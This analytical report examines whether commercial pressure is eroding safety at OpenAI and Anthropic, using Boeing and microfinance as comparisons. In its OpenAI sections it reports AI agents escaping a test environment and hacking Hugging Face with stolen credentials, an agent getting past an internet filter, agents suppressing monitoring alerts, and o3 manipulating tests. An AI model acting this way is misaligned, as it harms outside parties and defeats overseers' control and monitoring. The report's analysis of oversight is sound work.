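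*Reflections on safety* draws the parallel with AI, noting that general-purpose models often behave unexpectedly and that their makers do not fully understand why. AI developers are in one respect worse off than NASA, whose engineers knew the O-ring damage was a deviation because the O-rings had a specification. A language model has no comparable specification, so its developer has to decide from the first day of testing which surprises to accept.

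Rasmussen's and Vaughan's accounts share a weakness as predictions because both explain disasters that have already happened. Many organisations accept small anomalies or trim their procedures and never have an accident, but few researchers write books about them. People inside an organisation may be unable for years to tell sensible streamlining from dangerous drift.

Some organisations have resisted drift. After the submarine USS Thresher sank in 1963, the US Navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme that certifies the integrity of its submarines' hulls. *Reflections on safety* reports that the Navy has not lost a certified submarine since. The USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968, had gone uncertified because of schedule pressure. SUBSAFE shows that people can keep up strict habits for sixty years, though the Navy can delay a submarine without losing customers to a competitor.

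### What happened in microfinance

Microfinance, the business of making very small loans to poor people, provides some of the most useful evidence on how often commercial income displaces a mission. Many of these lenders began as charities and took investors' money to reach more borrowers, much as OpenAI did to train larger models. Critics soon accused them of drift. When the Mexican lender Compartamos sold shares to the public, a handful of people made $450 million. Muhammad Yunus, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work in microfinance, complained in 2011 that several lenders had put profit ahead of the poor.

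Researchers usually measure drift in microfinance by the size of the average loan, because a lender that moves to better-off customers makes larger loans. *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (Mersland and Strøm, 2010) analysed 379 lenders in 74 countries, using data from 1998 to 2008. The average loan did not grow, although income per head in developing countries almost doubled. Lending to groups and in rural areas, two other signs that a lender is reaching the poor, became more common, but the lenders' preference for women as clients weakened.

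Mersland and Strøm also found that the average loan rose with a lender's profit per client, as the critics would expect, and with its cost per client, which mattered more. A small loan takes nearly as much work as a large one, so an inefficient lender has a strong reason to abandon its poorest customers, while an efficient lender can seek profit and still afford to serve them. They mention an earlier study of 39 lenders that had converted into commercial institutions, which found that the lenders had improved their finances and kept to their mission.

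*Mission Drift in Microfinance* (2009), which used 2007 data on 600 lenders in 84 countries, is less reassuring. It found signs of drift among lenders that were commercialising rapidly, whose loans grew as wealthier clients arrived. The two results are compatible, since a few fast-changing lenders can drift while the industry as a whole does not. AI developers resemble the fast-changing lenders. Neither study is conclusive, because loans also grow when poor borrowers prosper. Also, most of the lenders that Mersland and Strøm examined had agreed to be rated so that they could attract outside funding, and may have been better run than others.

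Julie Battilana and Silvia Dorado compared two Bolivian lenders in *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* (2010). BancoSol grew out of a nonprofit in 1992 and hired a mixture of social workers and bankers. Its first chief executive spoke of "converting social workers into bankers and bankers into social workers". According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the two groups resented each other and fought so constantly that the bank could hardly operate. Los Andes, founded three years later, could learn from BancoSol's mistakes. It hired graduates with almost no work experience and trained them in both the social and banking aims, which slowed its growth at first. Battilana and Dorado concluded that early hiring and training are crucial for giving staff a shared identity, but can only partly relieve the tension between two purposes.

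An AI developer would find it hard to copy Los Andes, because it competes for experienced engineers and can't easily wait for novices to learn. But it can control its goals and how it organises its activities, which Battilana (2018), in *Cracking the organizational challenge of pursuing joint social and financial goals*, lists alongside hiring and training as practices that help an organisation keep two purposes. Over ten years, she interviewed founders and employees of hundreds of organisations, and the vast majority said that their social and financial goals did not always align.

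Microfinance is probably too favourable a comparison in one important way. The Stanford Social Innovation Review points out that a lender's borrowers are both its customers and the people it exists to help, so serving more of them advances the business and the mission together. The public that an AI developer promises to protect includes billions of people who are not its customers, and selling more to those who are does not automatically make everyone else safer.

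### When change is not drift

A company may depart from its original plans for good reasons. Grimes and colleagues define mission drift as a mismatch that outsiders see between what an organisation does and what they believe it to be. They distinguish changes that leaders coordinate, as when Google expanded into robotics and biotechnology, from changes that build up while leaders pay little attention, as with Nike's suppliers in the 1990s. They also distinguish changes to the core of the business from changes at its edges. Grimes and colleagues predict that outsiders will find a coordinated change more authentic, and will see a change to the core as a sign that the organisation is responding to the world around it.

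This theory corrects the assumption that all drift is bad, but it is about reputation. A well-explained change can satisfy the public and still make the public less safe. Grimes and colleagues expect a criticised organisation to first play down the change, justify it or restate its mission more broadly, and to reform its governance only if that fails.

*Anchors Aweigh?* (Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz, 2020), a published reply, objects that the theory treats a mission too simply, as a single purpose that guides the whole organisation. This matters for AI developers because OpenAI and Anthropic set out both to build very capable AI and to make sure that it goes well, and each has argued that it must be among the leaders to have any influence. On that view, raising billions and releasing stronger models are part of the mission, so they cannot prove drift by themselves. Evidence of drift has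 to come from what a company does when building AI faster conflicts with protecting the public.

### Where the comparison with Boeing fails

Boeing's critics describe a company that held down spending and returned cash to shareholders, whereas AI developers spend heavily and race one another. This difference removes one motive for neglecting safety, because testing a model costs little compared with training it, but it strengthens another, the wish to avoid delay. Suppose a safety test costs $5 million and causes a two-week delay to a model that would bring in $100 million a week. The delay costs $200 million, forty times as much as the test, so managers will be tempted to shorten the test even if its budget is generous. Competition adds to the temptation. Schuett and colleagues recall that after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google announced it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept.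 On balance, this difference makes drift more likely, but it is smaller than it seems, because Boeing was racing Airbus when it launched the 737 MAX.

Boeing had mature engineering standards to lose, such as giving every critical system a backup. Schuett and colleagues judged in 2023 that risk management at AI companies seemed less advanced than in aviation and that the industry had no established best practices. Leading developers have since published safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but each company writes its own and can revise it. No regulator certifies frontier models before release the way the FAA certifies aircraft. The public therefore starts with less protection than airline passengers had. Because their standards are less mature, AI developers also have more room to improve. A developer's tests could get better every year even while investors gained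 influence over its decisions, so drift and the quality of testing need to be assessed separately.

Aircraft accidents are visible and kill passengers of the airlines that buy the planes, and investigators could trace the cause of the MAX crashes. The victims of an AI failure may have no connection with the developer or its clients, for example if criminals use a model to attack a hospital's computers, and it may be hard to prove that the model made any difference. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality. It weakens the commercial penalty for carelessness, so here too AI developers have more reason to drift than Boeing had. However, the visibility of the first MAX crash did not prevent the second, and Boeing's share price reached its record between the two.

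A more encouraging difference from Boeing is that founders still lead OpenAI and Anthropic, which should slow any drift for as long as they stay and keep their views about risk. But Feldman and colleagues report that by September 2024, nine of OpenAI's eleven founders had stepped down or taken extended leave.

Safety can also attract business buyers. A bank or hospital that lets an AI model handle its records wants one that does not leak them, invent facts or follow strangers' instructions. A developer with a good reputation for safety can charge for it, and would lose sales by cutting the tests that support it. This gives AI developers a commercial reason to resist drift, but only on hazards that buyers notice and care about. Airlines wanted safe aircraft too, yet Southwest's contract for the MAX penalised Boeing if pilots needed simulator training. A bank has much less reason to pay extra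 for a model that refuses to help someone else build a weapon.

### Signs to look for

The general theories cannot settle whether a particular company is drifting, so one has to examine what the company does. The first four signs below would suggest drift, and the last would be evidence against it.

| Sign | What it would look like | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed commitments | The company weakens a published promise shortly before the promise would cost it something | It has learned that the rule was badly designed |
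| Lost authority of safety staff | They can comment on a release but no longer delay it | Another team has taken over their powers |
| Penalties for dissent | People who report hazards lose pay, projects or their jobs | The company had an unrelated reason to act |
| Shortened checks | Less time passes between the end of training and release, or fewer outsiders test the model | Better tools do the same work faster |
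| Costly choices made for safety | The company delays a product, withholds it or turns down revenue | The product was not ready to sell |

The alternative explanations have some merit, and outsiders often cannot rule them out. In 2020 a manager at Google told its researchers to withdraw a paper on the risks of language models or take their names off it. One of them, Timnit Gebru, said she would resign at a later date if the company did not explain itself, and Google accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Feldman and colleagues report that she called it a firing. About two months later Google dismissed her co-author Margaret Mitchell, citing breaches of its conduct and security rules. The sequence looks like a penalty for dissent, but Google gave different reasons, and outsiders cannot see all the records.

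Safety advisers' authority is easier to judge, because it becomes visible when a company wants to do something they oppose. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an ethics board on AI and policing for three years. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of its eleven members resigned, according to Schuett and colleagues. Until then, the board might have reassured people who did not ask whether it could stop a product.

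Choices that require a company to give something up deserve the most weight, since any company can publish a promise or appoint a committee. It matters how much is lost and who loses it. A two-week delay, for example, means little unless a rival was about to release a similar model. A few well-publicised sacrifices can also mislead, because outsiders rarely hear about the times a company faced the same choice and made no sacrifice. The most informative record would list every release that safety staff objected to and what the company then decided.

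## What has changed at OpenAI as it became a commercial company?

OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in March 2019, saying it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff (OpenAI, 2019). By the end of September 2026 it had revenue of roughly $50 billion a year, according to unnamed people cited in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over alleged breach of trust* (2026). Between those dates, OpenAI rewrote several of its promises, broke up two teams concerned with safety and dismissed three safety researchers. It also halted training and shelved a planned release after its models misbehaved.

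### The wording of the mission

American nonprofits must describe their mission in a yearly tax return, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether they still deserve their tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the wording in OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2024.

| Tax year | Main change |
|---|---|
| 2016 | OpenAI wants to "help the world build safe AI technology", "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
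| 2018 | It drops a sentence about openly sharing its plans and capabilities |
| 2021 | It now aims to "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" itself |
| 2022 | It adds that its AI should benefit humanity "safely" |
| 2024 | It cuts the text to one sentence, about ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity" |

The mission statement in OpenAI's tax return for 2023, which chief executive Sam Altman signed in November 2024, still contained the word "safely" (*Form 990*, 2024). The word was missing from the next return, which he signed a year later, just after the company's restructuring. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed the deletion and connected it with OpenAI's growing focus on profit. He said it would now be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times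 in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). OpenAI said the words had changed "to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity".

The missing word, "safely", has received more attention than it deserves. Of the eight returns before 2024, only those for 2022 and 2023 used it, not all of them as Gioino writes, though all eight mentioned "safe" AI in some form. The short mission statement wasn't new either, since OpenAI's 2018 Charter gives the mission in almost the same words and separately promises to do the research needed to make the technology safe. Even OpenAI's 2024 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* refers further down to AI that "safely benefits humanity".

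The deletion of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" is more informative. That phrase had been in every tax return since 2016, and by 2025 it was plainly untrue. Removing it made the official description reflect how commercial OpenAI had already become.

The Charter also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In April 2026 Altman published five new principles, and Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026) reports that this promise is not among them. Demystify is a minor outlet, but if it is right, OpenAI dropped the promise just as rivals were getting close enough for it to matter. That would be the first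 sign of drift in its clearest form. However, OpenAI had always kept the right to decide which rivals were safe enough to help, so the promise may never have constrained it much.

### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's rules for particular models matter more than its mission statement. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, graded each model's risk in four areas as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model only if the risk was medium or lower once safeguards were in place.

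The second version, from April 2025, has only two capability levels, high and critical. Before OpenAI releases a model with high capability, the model needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model with critical capability also needs them during development. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and said its other policies would deal with it. It also added research on newer dangers, such as models that hide their abilities or undermine safeguards.

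The most worrying change is that OpenAI may now relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. These conditions are better than nothing, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them, and it would do so when a rival's release had put it under the greatest schedule pressure.

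The framework also focused on release, but OpenAI's most serious incident so far happened during testing. After that incident, in August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules.

### Two safety teams

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, led it with Jan Leike. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune later reported, citing unnamed people, that the team had never received the promised fifth.

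Leike is a strong witness because he ran the work that he said OpenAI was neglecting, but he had also just lost a dispute over resources, and he did not name any model that OpenAI had released unsafely. John Schulman, the co-founder who took over responsibility for this research, gave a more favourable account when he left in August 2024. According to Channel 24's *OpenAI продовжує трясти*, a Ukrainian news report, he said that he was not leaving because of a lack of support for alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, and that OpenAI's leaders had been keen to invest in it. Leike and Schulman both moved to Anthropic.

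Weeks after the Superalignment team ended, OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations on critical safety decisions. Its job differed from the team's, because directors can question a release but cannot do the research that would make it safer. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, nevertheless treated the committee as the team's replacement. OpenAI (2024) listed Altman among the committee's first four members, so he was helping to review his own decisions. This has improved, as Altman later left the committee, the 2024 tax return describes it as independent, and OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, has since joined it.

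In September 2024 OpenAI formed a Mission Alignment team of six or seven people to promote the company's mission among staff and the public. It disbanded the team in February 2026, the newsletter Platformer reported. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist", and the others moved to different teams. OpenAI called this routine reorganisation, which is believable for such a small team. The team's work was closer to explaining the mission than to testing models, so disbanding it probably affected safety less than the loss of Superalignment did.

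Still, neither team lasted eighteen months. Moving safety researchers into product teams can bring them closer to decisions, but it can also let managers with a product to ship decide their pay and promotion. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing did the opposite and had all its engineers report to the chief engineer. Whether OpenAI's researchers lost authority depends on whom they report to now, which outsiders can't see.

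### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI already had a poor record on dissent. In April 2024 it fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says he was actually fired for raising security concerns with the board. A month later Vox reported that departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI then withdrew the condition, and Altman said he was embarrassed by it.

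In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI replied that rigorous debate was crucial and that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline".

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which its models broke into another company's servers. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was examining the incident from outside. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the three received different explanations:

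- Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).
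- Wang says the stated reason was that she had looked at an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it.

Korbak believes OpenAI actually dismissed him for warning over several months that it was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it is one of the best ways to catch them misbehaving. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni wrote that the three researchers lost their jobs for putting safety above OpenAI's near-term corporate interests.

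On 8 October they published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They urged the company to keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside it, to preserve the ability to monitor its models, and to tell employees clearly how they may work with outside safety groups. They also said their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

OpenAI answered the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that there was a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". It denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said it had never fired anyone for doing so. It also agreed with the letter about monitoring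 and outside evaluators. OpenAI has not said publicly what the breach was.

OpenAI's denial has some support from the researchers' own posts. The blogger thezvi, who is critical of the company, quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. Balesni had written publicly, as an employee, that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and OpenAI evidently tolerated that. The case for the researchers rests on the timing, the lack of written reasons, and statements by two of them that the stated offence was their contact with outside safety groups.

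Both sides could be partly right, since a company can have a real confidentiality rule and enforce it most strictly against people whose contacts have become awkward. It would help to know whether OpenAI had treated similar breaches by other employees the same way. The dispute appears unresolved, and no court or regulator is known to have ruled on it.

The dismissals are likely to make OpenAI's staff more careful about what they tell outsiders, even if OpenAI's account is entirely true. Like Boeing's delegated staff, Korbak had to keep outsiders informed about his own employer. Several of those Boeing staff did not tell the FAA what they knew about MCAS, and anyone who now does Korbak's old job has good reason to be just as cautious.

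### Time for testing

The evidence on testing time is mostly from before 2026. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about six months before it released the model in March 2023. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed tests of a later model, GPT-4o, into one week, and had invited staff to the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said the launch had been stressful but that it had not cut corners. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers were getting only days to test models, when they had previously had months.

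METR said in April 2025 that it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's new models, o3 and o4-mini, and less than it had for the earlier o1, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. Even so, METR noticed that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. OpenAI rejected the suggestion that it was compromising on safety.

OpenAI appears to have shortened its checks, but it also brought in more people to do them. It said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, that British and American government institutes and several private laboratories had tested early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of deception, hacking and the ability to work alone for long periods. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo, a specialist in models that deceive their developers,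 assessed GPT-5.6 Sol for its release in July 2026.

Adding outside testers can make up for some lost time, and better tools can speed up the work. But testers who have a week will miss a dangerous ability that takes two months to discover, no matter how many of them there are. OpenAI does not appear to publish a list of how many days each tester had with each model, which would show whether the time is still shrinking.

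### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment it believed was isolated from the internet. A swarm of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from this environment. Without any human telling them to, they used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and look for information that would help with their task. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

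A careful developer might also have failed to predict this, but the delay in noticing it is harder to excuse. US Rep. Casar's office wrote in an oversight letter (2026) that the intrusion seems to have begun several days before OpenAI knew of it. According to the same letter, Britain's AI Security Institute found that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had twice taken unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts during the institute's own tests. This is some evidence in OpenAI's favour, since containing these models was evidently difficult even for a government body with no product to sell.

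### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over the incident. He claims the company misled the public about the safety of its testing and created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the wider community. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that he called the attack predictable and blamed a culture inside OpenAI that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs of agents escaping, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

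These are allegations, and no court has ruled on any of them. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other developers have admitted to similar incidents, but that does not show that any of them was careful enough.

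Bonta described the attack as one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that this figure came from OpenAI, which told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. As with hazard reports at Boeing, the count does not show how dangerous the company is, because a developer with worse monitoring might have reported fewer incidents.

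The complaint also cites problems that OpenAI had disclosed publicly, including that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. If candid reports become evidence in court, OpenAI's lawyers will presumably want future reports to disclose less. Aviation handles this better, because American courts generally cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of an accident to decide claims for damages.

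Bonta's claim about OpenAI's culture is the one most like the accusation against Boeing, and it has the least public support so far. The incidents show failures of control, but showing that growth was the reason would require evidence like the House committee's documents on the 737 MAX, in which Boeing's own staff gave cost or training as the motive. The lawsuit might produce such documents if it gets far enough that OpenAI has to hand over internal records.

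The fines may be too small to hurt OpenAI. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, about two minutes of OpenAI's revenue. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The state's other demands are more serious. It wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants a judge to order changes in how the company works.

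### The pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI's response to the incident is the best evidence against the claim that it puts growth first. On 18 August it announced that it had paused for two weeks some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Its post *Path to Astra* adds that it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Six days later, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, to customers.

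The September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

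On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' summary of the report.

These decisions matter more than any published principle because they delayed work that OpenAI wanted to do. OpenAI stopped training within weeks of an incident that killed nobody. Boeing acted worse after the Lion Air crash, when it kept delivering the 737 MAX and defended the design until a second aircraft crashed.

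However, OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold GPT-6.1 Astra back, since business customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI would have made a clearer sacrifice by withholding a model that customers liked and that endangered only non-customers.

OpenAI also published a technical report on the Hugging Face incident in August and let METR publish a separate one. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit two days on site, then invited them back for a total of six days. By comparison, the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of the Boeing door plug took 17 months. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, but the article's main criticism comes from the investigators. They had so much material that they left much of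 the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

### Outside evaluators

In September 2026 Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Ten days later OpenAI published the principles it wanted evaluators to follow, which included giving the company time to fix problems before they published their findings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations. The table gives the terms that thezvi collected from the announcements (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

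| Assessor | Subject | Length | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months | OpenAI approves the employees it may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not given | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | It cannot publish results about internal-only models |
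| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not given | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

This is less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She compared the arrangement to being an employee who may talk about work only with approved colleagues. All three dismissed researchers also see the terms as a retreat from the promise. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

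The terms contain some real protections. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not only because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently, but Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a longer assessment, with broader access, in early 2027.

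All four assessments are about models and the tools for testing them, and this narrow focus is their biggest gap for judging OpenAI's safety culture. As thezvi points out, none covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Boeing's expert panel learned most from interviewing employees about fear, pressure and what happened to their reports, and nobody at OpenAI has the job of conducting such interviews.

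California's lawsuit cannot have prompted OpenAI's agreements with the assessors. OpenAI announced the assessors on the day California sued, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is dated three days earlier. The White House is a more likely influence, since OpenAI says the assessments also support its commitments under the accord it signed there in September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

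### Safety culture or reaction to exposure

Nearly all the evidence in OpenAI's favour dates from after July 2026, when journalists, Congress and California's attorney general were watching it. This evidence is hard to interpret because a company with a good safety culture and one that merely feared further embarrassment would probably both have paused.

An example with invented numbers shows how much outside scrutiny weakens a pause as evidence of a good safety culture. Suppose a company is equally likely to have a good safety culture or to react only to exposure. With a good safety culture, it pauses after 80% of serious warnings, whether or not anyone is watching. If it reacts only to exposure, it pauses after 70% of them under scrutiny but 10% when nobody outside knows. A pause under scrutiny then raises the probability of a good safety culture from 50% to 53%, while a pause that outsiders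 learn about only much later raises it to 89%.

OpenAI's conduct before July is therefore especially informative, but the evidence is mixed. In February and March 2026, developers including OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). No public scandal had forced OpenAI to do that, although the participants could decide which non-public information METR disclosed. However, Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier escapes. If OpenAI's records show that staff reported such escapes and managers continued the tests, the later pauses will look much more like a reaction to exposure, but if managers stopped the tests after those reports, California's case will be considerably weaker.

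The 20 September incident may be the most encouraging. In July, another company disclosed the break-in before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the cause. In September, OpenAI found the problem in its own training run and stopped the run. OpenAI was under intense scrutiny by then, but scrutiny alone does not enable a company to notice what its agents are doing, and better monitoring would be an improvement whatever the motive.

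An anonymous survey of OpenAI's staff would help too, especially if it asked whether they had felt pressure to approve a test or release and what happened to colleagues who objected. Boeing ran a survey like this in 2016, and the public saw the results only because of a whistleblower. OpenAI could publish its results every year.

GPT-6.1 Astra will be another test if OpenAI decides to release it after all. The company would have to show that the model now stays within its authorised limits, and preferably have an outside assessor confirm it. If OpenAI instead decided that the old limits had been too strict, it would be doing what NASA did with the damaged O-rings.

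## What has changed at Anthropic on its way to the stock market?

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of its approach to safety, which is a reason to expect their company to resist drift better than most. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its best-known safety promise, but it also refused a demand from the Pentagon, even though refusing did the company considerable harm. Nine months later it sold shares to the public for the first time.

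### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted AI models into safety levels loosely based on the biosafety levels for dangerous germs. Each higher level required stronger safeguards against theft and misuse. Anthropic promised that if its models became too capable for its safeguards, it would pause training until the safeguards caught up. The policy allowed an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly, but not for ordinary competition.

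Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic no longer has to pause development if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company now publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its planned safeguards, and Risk Reports on the dangers of its models.

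Anthropic mainly argued that if a careful company stopped alone, careless ones would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its influence and the advanced models it needs for safety research. Anthropic also said that it often could not tell clearly from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company probably could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. The problem with the tests would be a good reason to rewrite the rule even if Anthropic had no competitors.

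Critics reply that a promise to pause is only worth having when pausing would set a company back. The newsletter Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Anthropic's new rule requires a pause mainly when one company is far ahead, which is when pausing would set it back least. If three developers followed the rule and were within a month of one another, none would have a significant lead, so none would have to pause, even if all three believed that their next model was dangerous.

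The critics are right about the incentive, and the change looks like the first sign of drift, because Anthropic weakened its promise before keeping it could cost the company much. There is no public evidence that Anthropic was about to have to pause in February, but its rivals were close, and a pause would have become far more expensive by the autumn. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had a similar escape clause since April 2025, so Anthropic's rules no longer look clearly stricter than OpenAI's on this point.

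Anthropic may also make the policy stricter in one respect. In November it told investors it was considering whether to require people to review decisions in some of its research and development, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. This matters because Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

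### Bills that depend on growth

An American company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a prospectus, called a Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic (2026) announced its filing on 26 October and added third-quarter results a week later.

| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
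| Net loss | $66.3 billion | $23.29 billion |

The large net losses are mostly an accounting effect. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that convert into shares, and as the company became more valuable, the rising value of those notes was recorded as a loss. The operating result is a better guide to the business. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* explains that the operating result includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

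Anthropic's future bills put it under more pressure than its current losses. It has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. About $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months of 30 September, and The Standard reports that Anthropic expects to incur about $447.5 billion before the end of 2030. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion a year. The payments would slightly exceed that in the first year and then average about $116 billion a year until 2031.

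Anthropic might be able to escape some of these bills. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* counted at least $417 billion in the original filing that the company must pay however its business performs, and said that cancellable or planned contracts could nearly double this. But Anthropic has to pay some suppliers even for computing it doesn't use, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*

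A pause would also hurt revenue. TechCentral.ie reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, a Swedish report by Dagens PS on a draft of the prospectus, points out that many of Anthropic's largest customers have no long contract and can leave. In 2023 Anthropic could have stopped training for six months and mainly lost time. Doing so now would leave it with ageing products and enormous computing bills, which gives its managers a strong reason to conclude that the next model is safe enough.

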